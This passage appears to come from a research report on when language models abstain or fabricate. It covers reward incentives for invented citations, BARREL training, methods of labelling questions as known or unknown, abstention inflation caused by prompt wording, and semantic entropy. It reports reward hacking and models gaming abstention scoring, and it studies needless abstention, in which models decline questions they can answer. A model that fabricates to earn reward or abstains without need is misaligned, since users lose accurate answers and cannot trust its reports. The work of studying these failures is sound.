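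A harder objection, raised in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), is that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the original ones. Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it wasn't. Post-trained models may simply follow the instruction to supply citations. Proving that rewards cause fabrication would require changing the reward during training and comparing the results, which Naboulsi did not do.

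It is also unclear whether models can follow a stated penalty. In the *Nature* study, the four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. Moon found almost no such effect in 12 versions of smaller open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate may therefore reflect only the wording of the prompt.

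When each error lost 3 or 9 points, all four leading models scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. This gives some support to a concern that KRWG (2026) attributes to Hao Peng of the University of Illinois, that models trained to say "I don't know" will learn to game the scoring. A benchmark that penalises errors also has to show how many questions a model answers correctly.

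Other critics accept the diagnosis but doubt that companies will act on it. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that confidence thresholds would reduce fabrication but harm the user experience. Xing adds that checking whether an answer is reliable takes more computation than guessing. In Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, Xing predicts that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer. Velldal partly disagrees in the same article, saying that people want clear answers but not wrong ones, though an overcautious model wouldn't be much use either.

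OpenAI argues that better search and larger models won't settle the dispute, because some questions have no available answer, whatever the model's size or tools. When a search finds nothing, accuracy-only grading still rewards a guess.

### Whether evaluations now penalise errors

Some evaluations do penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. They consider it better than measuring accuracy alone, but not suitable for every use, because an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift.

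Other evaluations report errors separately but do not necessarily deduct points for them. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes results from AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The 4.2% rate, for a then-unreleased Google model, was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* has a section on factuality alongside sections on coding and computer use. Accuracy scores elsewhere can still draw attention away from a low error rate in such a report, which is why Kalai and colleagues want penalties in the main benchmarks as well as in specialised ones.

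*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam scores how often models get easy questions right every time, and that the leading model reached 92.4%. A test like this can detect a model that answers correctly in nine runs and fabricates in the tenth. But rewarding consistently correct answers to easy questions is different from rewarding a model for consistently abstaining on a question it can't answer.

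## BARREL: a model trained to abstain, run four times

In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained three small open reasoning models to abstain, then asked each model every test question four times. On 15% to 19% of the questions, the model answered in some runs and abstained in others.

Before this training, the models abstained on fewer than 1% of questions. Yang and colleagues read 50 wrong replies from each model to see how the reasoning had failed. In about half of them, long and inconclusive reasoning ended in a sudden guess. In roughly another third, the model found the correct answer but abandoned it after further reasoning.

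### Labelling questions as known or unknown

To teach a model when to abstain, a developer first has to find questions it can't answer. Yang and colleagues sampled many answers to each training question. They labelled a question "known" if at least one answer matched the reference answer, and "unknown" if none did.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced the procedure in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They gave Google's PaLM 2-S each question in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. For 36% of the questions, none of the answers was correct. Another 17% counted as known because at least one sampled answer was correct, even though all ten greedy answers were wrong.

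This rule counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose a model has no information about the bridge engineer's birth year and spreads its guesses evenly over thirty years. At least one of 160 sampled answers would be right 99.6% of the time, so the question would almost certainly count as known.

Other methods use fewer answers. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) compared a single answer per question with the reference. It then trained the model on the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A variant, R-Tuning-U, labels questions without using reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers always get "I am unsure", however much the model knows.

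R-Tuning-U treats two wordings of the same answer as different answers. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* by using semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. If the entropy was above a chosen threshold, they set the training reply to "I don't know the answer". Otherwise they used the model's own low-temperature answer, whether or not it was right. Their method reduced hallucination rates by up to 30.1% for sentence-length answers and up to 8.7% for short ones, compared with both versions of R-Tuning.

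| Method | Answers per question | A question counts as unknown if |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 1 | the answer is wrong |
| R-Tuning-U | 10, temperature 0.7 | its answers vary more than those to half the questions |
| Semantic entropy | 10, temperature 1.0 | the entropy is above a threshold |
| BARREL | many, from several prompts | no answer is right |

### How nearly identical questions get opposite labels

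All four rules turn a noisy estimate into a yes or a no. Suppose a model has never seen the birthdays of two strangers and guesses evenly among 365 dates. With 160 sampled answers per question, each question has a 36% chance of getting at least one correct answer by luck. There is therefore a 46% chance that one question will count as known and the other as unknown, even though the model knows neither answer.

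Semantic entropy has the same problem. If nine of ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.33, and if eight agree, it is at least 0.50. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine thresholds, including 0.5, which an eight-to-two split barely exceeds. At that threshold, a single sample can determine whether the model learns to answer or to abstain. If the model gives its main answer 85% of the time on each of two questions, the questions will get opposite labels about half the time.

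Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, looked for such conflicts in two Llama models. They compared the last-layer hidden states of questions labelled for answering with those of questions labelled "I don't know", and found many pairs with nearly identical states but opposite labels. Supervised training teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies of its labels, so a model that can't tell such questions apart will learn to abstain on them in some runs and answer in others.

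Their remedy was to keep only the known questions that the model answered with the most certainty and the unknown questions that it answered with the least. They also dropped unknown questions that the model got better at during a short training trial, because the questions' labels would soon be out of date. In one trial on a multiple-choice test, the model improved on 69% of the questions it had initially been likely to get wrong.

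Llama 3 8B's error rate on that test was 21.6% with labelling by correctness alone and 9.6% with the full method. But correct answers also fell, from 63.9% to 53.3%, although Zhu and colleagues had set out to stop models abstaining on questions they could answer. Discarding borderline questions removes contradictory examples from training, but it also removes the questions on which the model is most likely to flip.

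### The supervised stage and the fixed reward

Yang and colleagues kept the borderline questions. For the supervised stage, they had GPT-4 write a piece of reasoning for each question. In its reasoning for known questions, GPT-4 found the correct answer, compared it with alternatives and confirmed it. For unknown questions, it considered several candidates, found no good evidence for any of them and ended with "Sorry, I don't know". GPT-4 had the correct answer in both cases, but for unknown questions they told it to pretend it didn't. The models trained on about three known questions for every unknown one.

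In the reinforcement stage, the model writes eight responses to each question. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention −0.5 and a wrong answer −1. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes responses that score above the eight-response average more probable and the others less probable.

If an answer has a probability q of being correct, its average score is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. This equals −0.5, the score for abstaining, when q is 25%, so abstaining scores higher on average only when q is below 25%. In the scoring system that Kalai and colleagues propose, this corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.25 and a penalty of a third of a point for a wrong answer.

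The two stages therefore teach the model opposite behaviors on some questions. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, many samples will almost certainly include a correct answer, so the supervised stage teaches the model to answer. The reinforcement stage then rewards it for abstaining. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the supervised labels are wrong and expect reinforcement to partly correct their effect.

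Varying the reward shows how much it matters. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 3,000 test questions.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 0.2% | 71.7% |
| Supervised stage only | 31.9% | 17.9% | 50.2% |
| Both stages, abstaining scores −1 | 48.9% | 0.9% | 50.2% |
| Both stages, abstaining scores −0.5 | 40.7% | 29.7% | 29.6% |

The last two rows start from the same supervised model and differ only in the reward for abstaining. When an abstention scored no better than a wrong answer, reinforcement learning removed nearly all the abstentions the model had learned in the supervised stage. This comparison largely supplies the experiment that Naboulsi found missing from the incentive account. The share of wrong answers differed by about 20 points between the two rows, much more than chance variation in training. Over five repeats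 with different random seeds, that share had a standard deviation of about 4 points.

Reinforcement learning alone, applied to the original model with the −0.5 reward, produced abstentions on only 3% of questions. GRPO can favour abstaining only if at least one of the eight responses in a group abstains, which happens less than 2% of the time for a model that abstains in 0.2% of runs.

### Four runs per question

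To see whether the trained models abstained consistently, Yang and colleagues ran each test question four times, counted the questions with mixed results, and compared the rates with those of the original models.

| Model | After training: answered and abstained | Before training: correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19.43% | 31.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.13% | 23.13% |
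| Qwen3-8B | 14.87% | 18.97% |

The BARREL paper concludes that the training made the models more stable, but the columns measure different things. The first counts questions on which a model both answered and abstained, while the second counts questions on which it gave both correct and incorrect answers. A trained model that gives one correct date and three wrong ones counts as consistent in the first column.

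On the first column's measure, training made the models less stable. This is hardly surprising, since the original models almost never abstained and so could rarely switch between abstaining and answering. They abstained in 0.2% to 0.7% of runs, so at most about 3% of questions could have had an abstention among their four runs. A fair comparison would sort every reply as correct, wrong or abstaining, both before and after training.

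Some of the original models' flips may also be scoring errors. Yang and colleagues marked answers by matching strings of text, which agreed with human judgement on 88 of the 100 replies checked. A correct answer in unexpected wording could therefore count as wrong in one of the four runs.

### What a rate of 19.43% can mean

If a model abstains on a question with probability p, the chance that k runs all abstain is p^k and the chance that they all answer is (1 − p)^k. The remaining probability is the chance of a mixture:

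chance of mixed runs = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

If a model abstains on a question 5% of the time, it has an 18.5% chance of both abstaining and answering across four runs. If it abstains 50% of the time, the chance is 87.5%. The Llama model's rate of 19.43% would therefore fit a model that abstains about 5% of the time on every question, or one that abstains half the time on 22% of the questions and never switches between abstaining and answering on the rest.

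The overall abstention rate narrows this down a little. If p were near 5% on every question, the model would abstain in about 5% of runs, but it abstained on 29.7% of questions. The formula gives the same result for 95% as for 5%, however, so two quite different models still fit both figures:

- One abstains about 5% of the time on 73% of the questions and about 95% of the time on the other 27%. It has a clear preference on every question and occasionally departs from it.
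- The other always abstains on 19% of the questions, never abstains on 59%, and is evenly split on the remaining 22%.

A user could correct most of the first model's lapses by asking three times and taking the majority, but on the second model's borderline questions this would be no better than a coin toss. More runs would distinguish the two models.

| Runs per question | Mixed, if every question has a p near 5% or 95% | Mixed, if 22% of questions have a p of 50% |
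|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 19% |
| 10 | 42% | 22% |
| 20 | 66% | 22% |
| 100 | over 99% | 22% |

Even four runs could help if Yang and colleagues had reported how the mixed questions split. The first model would split three-to-one on 92% of its mixed questions, and the second on 57%. That would identify the overall pattern, but not the abstention probability of any one question. The chance of exactly one abstention in four runs is 17% if a question's abstention probability is 5%, and 25% if it is 50%, so a single abstention is very weak evidence either way.

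The same distinction applies to estimates of what models know. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses eight responses per question, which is enough to estimate the share of facts a model usually gets right to within half a percentage point. But the estimate of how often the model gets a single borderline fact right is typically off by about 18 points.

### Repeated runs on newer models

*AgentAbstain* (2026) is the closest comparison for more recent models. It is a benchmark of 526 tasks for AI agents, some of which an agent should decline. GPT-5.5 was given each task three times. It passed in some runs and failed in others on 16.2% of the tasks where it should have abstained and 9.6% of the tasks where it should have acted. For Kimi K2.5, at temperature zero, the rates were 37.3% and 23.2%.

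GPT-5.5's mixed-run rate of 16.2% in three runs would be between 19% and 22% in four, according to the mixed-run formula. That is close to the rate for BARREL's Llama model, although GPT-5.5 was tested on agent tasks, not factual questions. So even a far more capable model may abstain inconsistently.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. Each model answered every question three times, but the published abstention rates pool the runs, so they don't show how many questions were mixed. When a correct option was available, ChatGPT Astra abstained in 63% of runs. That would make 70% of the questions mixed if it had a 63% chance of abstaining on each one, but none if it always abstained on 63% of them and never on the rest. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained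 when a correct option was available, so none of those questions were mixed, but it also abstained in only 1.5% of runs when every option was wrong.

### Rewards for stable abstention

BARREL's reward scores each response separately and gives no credit for making the same choice every time. Small inconsistencies may also be hard to train away. If a model abstains 5% of the time on a question, 66% of its groups of eight responses will contain no abstention, so GRPO can't use those groups to compare abstaining with answering.

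Yang and colleagues also note that a fixed reward ties the model to one confidence threshold. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that use search, varies the reward instead. Abstaining earns a larger reward on questions the model rarely gets right and a smaller one on easier questions, with a further adjustment if a training batch contains too many or too few abstentions. But a batch can have the right number of abstentions even if the model switches between abstaining and answering on every question in it when asked repeatedly.

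*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) comes closer to rewarding consistency. The model writes ten responses to a question, each an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as abstaining. Training rewards "sure" if at least five responses give the same answer, and "unsure" if fewer than five do. Correct answers earn a separate reward.

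If the ten responses give ten different birth years for the bridge engineer, the reward favours "unsure" for all ten, which is consistent abstention. But if six responses give 1841 and the other four each give a different year, the reward favours "sure" for the six and "unsure" for the four. A model could therefore earn the full confidence reward and still switch between answering and abstaining.

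An and Xu trained on one set of questions and tested on others. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, Llama 3 8B originally answered 68.4% of questions correctly. That fell to 26.3% after R-Tuning, 24.0% after fine-tuning on semantic entropy, and 61.7% after An and Xu's own method. The two older methods made the model abstain on many questions it could answer. An and Xu used greedy decoding for these tests, so the results don't show how often any of the models would flip between abstaining and answering.

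Another approach leaves the decision to a separate program, which withholds an answer if a confidence score is too low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained models only to answer accurately and then applied a confidence threshold. When the methods answered the same share of questions, the error rate among answers averaged 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method with a fixed reward for abstaining, and 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning.

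Their confidence score came from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Yang and colleagues had tried a similar classifier and got an AUROC of 0.529, barely better than guessing, so the approach depends heavily on how well the classifier works. A fixed threshold always gives the same decision for the same score, but the score can change if the model samples a different answer in the next run, so the program may withhold one invented date and let another through.

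## Adding an "Unknown" option to the prompt

Yang and colleagues had to retrain their models to make them abstain, but changing the prompt can also raise abstention sharply, even on questions that have an answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues added "Unknown" to the permitted answers and found that models chose it on about a third of true/false logic puzzles (*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, 2025, revised 2026). They call this abstention inflation, and argue that a model may abstain because the prompt offers the option, not because it lacks the answer.

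### Logic puzzles with a third answer

Each puzzle gives some facts and a hypothesis, and the model reasons in writing before it labels the hypothesis true or false. Half of the 1,000 puzzles come from FLD, a computer-generated set with deliberately odd content (for example, whether Kendra is presidential may depend on whether a greenbottle is "a thirstiness"). The other half come from FOLIO, which people wrote in more natural language. Every hypothesis in the main test was either true or false, so "Unknown" was never correct.

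| Model | Puzzles | Correct without "Unknown" | Correct with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

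On average, the models abstained on 34.5% of the puzzles, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. These figures may not hold for the public versions of the models. Ling and colleagues warn that the models performed very differently because a partner company ran them on its own hardware.

The same change had little effect on four-option multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and no model chose it on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set.

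Ling and colleagues then varied the puzzle prompt to see what affected abstention. Labelling the three answers A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points, and moving "Unknown" to first or second place changed it by at most 4.1. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. Even with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" in its place, the rate stayed within 6.2 points of the rate for "Unknown". One reply described its choice of "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

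They conclude that the extra option triggers abstention, whatever it is called. But the instructions in the "Cerulean" prompt still included the question of whether the hypothesis was true, false or "undetermined" ("uncertain" for FOLIO), so a model could easily infer what the third label meant. The multiple-choice prompt had a fifth option added, but no such wording.

In these puzzles, "Unknown" also means that the facts neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis. FLD and FOLIO both include other puzzles for which that is the correct answer. A model that chooses "Unknown" may therefore be making a logical mistake rather than abstaining.

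### Whether the models could have answered

Ling and colleagues then tested whether the models could solve the puzzles they had abstained on. In a follow-up message in each conversation, they told the model that the question could be reasoned out, asked it to pay more attention, and required it to choose true or false. The models were then right 66.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

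If a model either knows an answer for certain or guesses with a 50% chance of being right, a score of 66.1% means it knew 32% of the answers and guessed the rest. But a model that was 66% confident of every answer would get the same score. Under the 3-point penalty for errors described earlier, the second model should abstain every time.

The main results also suggest that many abstentions reflected real difficulty. The models abstained on 34.5% of puzzles, but accuracy fell by only 19.8 points, so they had probably been right on about 57% of those puzzles when they had to choose true or false. Wrong answers fell from about 21% of all puzzles to 6%, and accuracy on the puzzles the models still answered rose from 79% to 91%. With a 3-point penalty for each error, adding "Unknown" would have raised the average score from about 0.18 to 0.42.

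Ling and colleagues present GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which had by far the highest abstention rate, as the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty. But when forced to answer the puzzles it had abstained on, the model was right only 52.5% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. The highest accuracy on this test for any model and puzzle set was 83.4%, so the argument is much stronger in some cases than in others.

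A correct forced answer can also come from incomplete reasoning. In one FOLIO puzzle, the premises imply that Jack is human and therefore not a phone, so the hypothesis that he is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano missed this and concluded only that the premises didn't require Jack to be an iPhone, so it chose "Uncertain" when given three options. The same reasoning leads naturally to "False" when there are only two options, and "False" happens to be correct.

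Ling and colleagues also asked the models why they had abstained. For every model and puzzle set, the reason given in at least 94.6% of cases was that the question was objectively unanswerable, not that it was too difficult. This was wrong, since every puzzle had an answer. But "Unknown" means unanswerable in these puzzles, and the reason given is consistent with the models having failed to find a proof, so it is weak evidence that they had the answer and denied it.

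The written reasoning behind abstentions does not settle the matter either. An automatic classifier judged that 40.6% of it pointed to the correct answer and 37.4% to the opposite one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The models' "Unknown" answers were still somewhat informative. The models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time when it was the correct answer. In a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable puzzles, about 71% of the "Unknown" answers would be correct.

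### The layer-by-layer test

Ling and colleagues also looked for the point inside a network where the extra option takes effect. They compared three versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B: the base model, one trained on example replies, and one trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer directly into token scores, skipping the remaining layers. At the end of the prompt, they compared the score for "UNKNOWN" with the scores for the two answers, "PROVED" and "DISPROVED". Adding the "Unknown" option raised the relative score of "UNKNOWN" sharply only in the last eight of 33 layers. At the final layer, the increase was 11.7 logits in the model trained on example replies, which multiplies the odds of "UNKNOWN" by about 120,000. The increase was 5.4 logits in the base model and 0.6 in the reinforcement-learning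 version.

Ling and colleagues interpret this increase as late layers overriding an answer that the model already has, mainly because of training on example replies. But we should expect some increase once a prompt lists "UNKNOWN" as a permitted reply. They also acknowledge that they didn't check whether the middle layers favoured the correct answer. And the final score for "UNKNOWN" was within one logit of its score on puzzles that the model got wrong even without the option, so it does little to distinguish needless abstention from real difficulty.

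Ling and colleagues tested Google's Gemma models at four sizes, and the results give some support to the link with training. At the two smallest sizes, the versions trained to follow instructions abstained more than the base versions, though they were also more accurate. At the two largest, both versions abstained at almost the same rate.

### Three more runs of the same puzzle

To see whether the models would abstain again, Ling and colleagues reran each puzzle that had drawn an abstention three more times with the same prompt. In 66.1% of cases, the model abstained all three times. (The share of correct forced answers is also 66.1%, by coincidence.) They compare this with the 8.2% expected if a model were equally likely to abstain on every puzzle in a set. They calculated the 8.2% by cubing the abstention rate for each model and puzzle set, then averaging the six results.

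The gap shows that abstention probabilities differ widely between puzzles. Difficulty is one reason, since abstention rose with the number of proof steps. However, it could exceed 20% even on puzzles with one to three steps.

Ling and colleagues also conclude that abstention inflation is "not stochastic noise". The result rules out a single abstention rate shared by all the puzzles, but not random variation on each one. If a model had an 87% chance of abstaining on every affected puzzle, it would abstain three times in a row 66% of the time, even though each run would still be random.

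In the remaining 34% of cases, the model answered at least once after abstaining the first time. These cases make up about 12% of all the puzzles. The total share with mixed replies is probably higher, because Ling and colleagues did not rerun the puzzles the model answered the first time. For comparison, the BARREL models both answered and abstained on 15% to 19% of questions across four runs.

Temperature had little effect on the overall abstention rate. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the rate by at most 7.4 percentage points in the two models tested, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and OLMo 3 7B Instruct. The services running the other two commercial models appeared to ignore the setting. As with the robot planner discussed earlier, a steady overall rate doesn't show that a model abstains on the same questions in every run.

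### Wording and questions about facts

A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but a model that never learned the bridge engineer's birth date can't work it out by reasoning. In other studies, wording also changes how often models abstain on factual questions, sometimes by more than in Ling and colleagues' experiments.

The small open models that Moon tested for compliance with stated penalties also responded strongly to wording. Without a scoring rule, they abstained on an average of 4% of 500 short trivia questions. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 54%. Moon also tried several wordings of the rule that set a 75% confidence threshold.

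| Wording | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 20% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| Rule expressed as point penalties | 24% |
| Rule with a request for brevity | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Rule with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Some of these abstentions were unnecessary. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, OLMo 3 7B declined nearly all the questions. When told never to abstain, it got 32% of 483 declined questions right and about two-thirds wrong. This suggests that a model can abstain even when it has the answer, and the evidence is clearer than in the true/false puzzles because lucky guesses are rare on open-ended trivia.

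Moon's percentages come from greedy decoding, but changing the prompt's wording changes the logits, so it can change how often repeated runs agree. If a new wording raised the probability of abstaining on the engineer's birth date from 4% to 54%, the chance that ten runs would include both abstentions and answers would rise from about one in three to nearly 100%.

A question's framing affects how often models abstain, even when the prompt doesn't mention abstaining. On the invented terms and names in *PhantomBench*, six models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, which presumes that it exists. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the rates were 4% and 55% on a smaller set of invented terms at low reasoning effort.

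*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored models on answering questions that had answers and abstaining on questions that didn't. Changing the form of the prompt shifted Llama 3 8B's score by up to 16 percentage points. But one of the alternative prompts required an answer, so this range doesn't come only from rewording the same instruction.

Longer instructions that describe when not to answer can also help. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that they made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, without much increase in needless abstention. Reasoning models also often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, which is the opposite of abstention inflation.

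Adding an option to abstain to a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer even if the model rarely chooses that option. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) added "I don't know" to the options given to four small models. On one test, a Qwen model changed two of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different option. Counting every changed answer as an abstention cut the average error rate across all the models and tests from 40% to 20% of questions, but it also discarded some correct answers.

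*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's uncertainty on medical exam questions by how many answer options it had to keep to have a 90% chance of including the correct one. For most models, adding an option to abstain increased this number more than deleting key facts from the question did, though part of the increase may come from having one more option to keep. Even with the option to abstain, in a sample of questions with key facts removed, the models abstained in only 13% of the cases where human reviewers thought they should.

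Earlier messages in a conversation can also raise or lower a model's abstention rate. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports tests in which models received evidence that didn't settle a question, sometimes after a message stating an answer. Gemma's abstention rate fell by 32 percentage points when that message was a confident statement in the assistant's own voice, and GPT-OSS's rose by 41 points when a user insisted on the answer. But the insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and the researchers counted "I can't confirm that" as an abstention, so that request may explain part of the increase.

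## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement in meaning

An abstention rate shows how often a model declines a question, but not whether its answers in the other runs agree. Comparing the text of those answers isn't enough to measure agreement, because two replies about the bridge engineer, "1841" and "He was born in 1841", are different strings with the same meaning.

In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy to solve this problem. With Jannik Kossen, they revised the method and tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), which is also the source of this report's definition of confabulation.

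### From ten samples to one number

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 if one outcome has all the probability, and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if ten outcomes are equally probable.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that is asked for the capital of France. It replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If the replies are treated as three separate outcomes, their entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second reply had been "Rome". Merging the two Paris replies leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

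The method tests for entailment to decide which replies to merge. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two replies count as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. For example, "He was born on 12 March 1841" entails "He was born in 1841", but not the reverse, so the method doesn't merge them. The software puts the question in front of each reply, since "Paris" alone isn't a statement. For this test, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

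The software goes through the samples in order. The first reply starts a group. The software compares each later reply with the first member of every existing group and adds it to a group if entailment holds in both directions. A reply that matches no group starts a new one. The last step is to add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups:

p(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} p(s | x)

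semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c | x) ln p(c | x)

Here x is the prompt, s is one complete reply and c is a group of replies with the same meaning.

### Weighting by probability or by count

Nobody can list every reply a model might give, so researchers estimate the group probabilities from a few samples in one of two ways.

The probability-weighted version uses the probability that the model gave each sampled reply, which is the product of the reply's token probabilities. This product shrinks as a reply gets longer, so Farquhar and colleagues replace it with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a step known as length normalisation. They say this normalisation works in practice but has little theoretical justification. The resulting group totals can exceed 1, so they rescale the totals to add up to 1.

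The counting version, called discrete semantic entropy, uses only the share of replies in each group. If six of ten replies have the same meaning, that group's probability is 0.6. This works on any model whose replies a researcher can read, including commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. It performed about as well as the weighted version.

The 2023 paper used a different estimator, which averages −ln p over the groups with equal weight. For the Paris example it yields 1.20 instead of 0.33, because London counts as much as Paris. The Oxford researchers report in their blog post on the later study that weighting each group by its probability gave much better results. LM-Polygraph, a popular software package, still offers the older estimator as an option, according to its *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*. Two studies that report "semantic entropy"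 may therefore have computed different quantities.

The choice of estimator matters when some replies are abstentions. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" (four tokens) half the time, and otherwise names one of thirty equally probable birth years in an eight-token sentence. Ten samples might contain five abstentions and five different years. Counting the replies gives an entropy of 1.50, while weighting them by length-normalised probability gives 1.35 if every token apart from the opening and the year is practically certain.

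But some studies, including *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), use the plain product of token probabilities. Each abstention then has a weight of 0.5 and each year a weight of only 0.017, so the five abstentions get 97% of the total and the entropy drops to 0.19. The formula counts "I don't know" twice, once for its probability and again for appearing five times. The low entropy makes the model look almost certain, even though it guesses wildly in half its runs.

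### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral Instruct. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers, and the researchers withheld those passages to make errors more common.

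For each question, a model wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the reference answer. The model then wrote ten more answers at temperature 1, and GPT-3.5 grouped them by checking for entailment. The experiment tested whether high entropy among these ten answers predicted that the low-temperature answer was wrong.

They compared semantic entropy with three other methods. Naive entropy is calculated without grouping answers by meaning. For P(True), they showed the model its own sampled answers and asked it whether the leading one was true. For embedding regression, they trained a classifier on the model's final hidden state to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The AUROCs below are averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

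| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Grouping therefore added about 0.10 to the AUROC. It had added much less in the 2023 experiments, where the largest model tested had an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.83 with semantic entropy and 0.80 with length-normalised entropy. The earlier models mostly answered in a word or two, which leaves little room for rewording, while the later ones wrote full sentences. The Oxford group also found software bugs that had lowered the earlier results.

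The judge recorded whether an answer was wrong, but not why. Some errors were presumably consistent, and semantic entropy can't detect those, so Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

They also applied the counting version to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. They had GPT-4 split each biography into factual claims, because sampling whole biographies repeatedly would mostly show differences in the order of facts. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. GPT-4 wrote six questions that each claim might answer, then answered each question three more times. They computed the entropy of those three answers plus the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. This beat both a variant of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Most of the method's errors came from questions that missed the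 point of the claim.

### Later tests and variants

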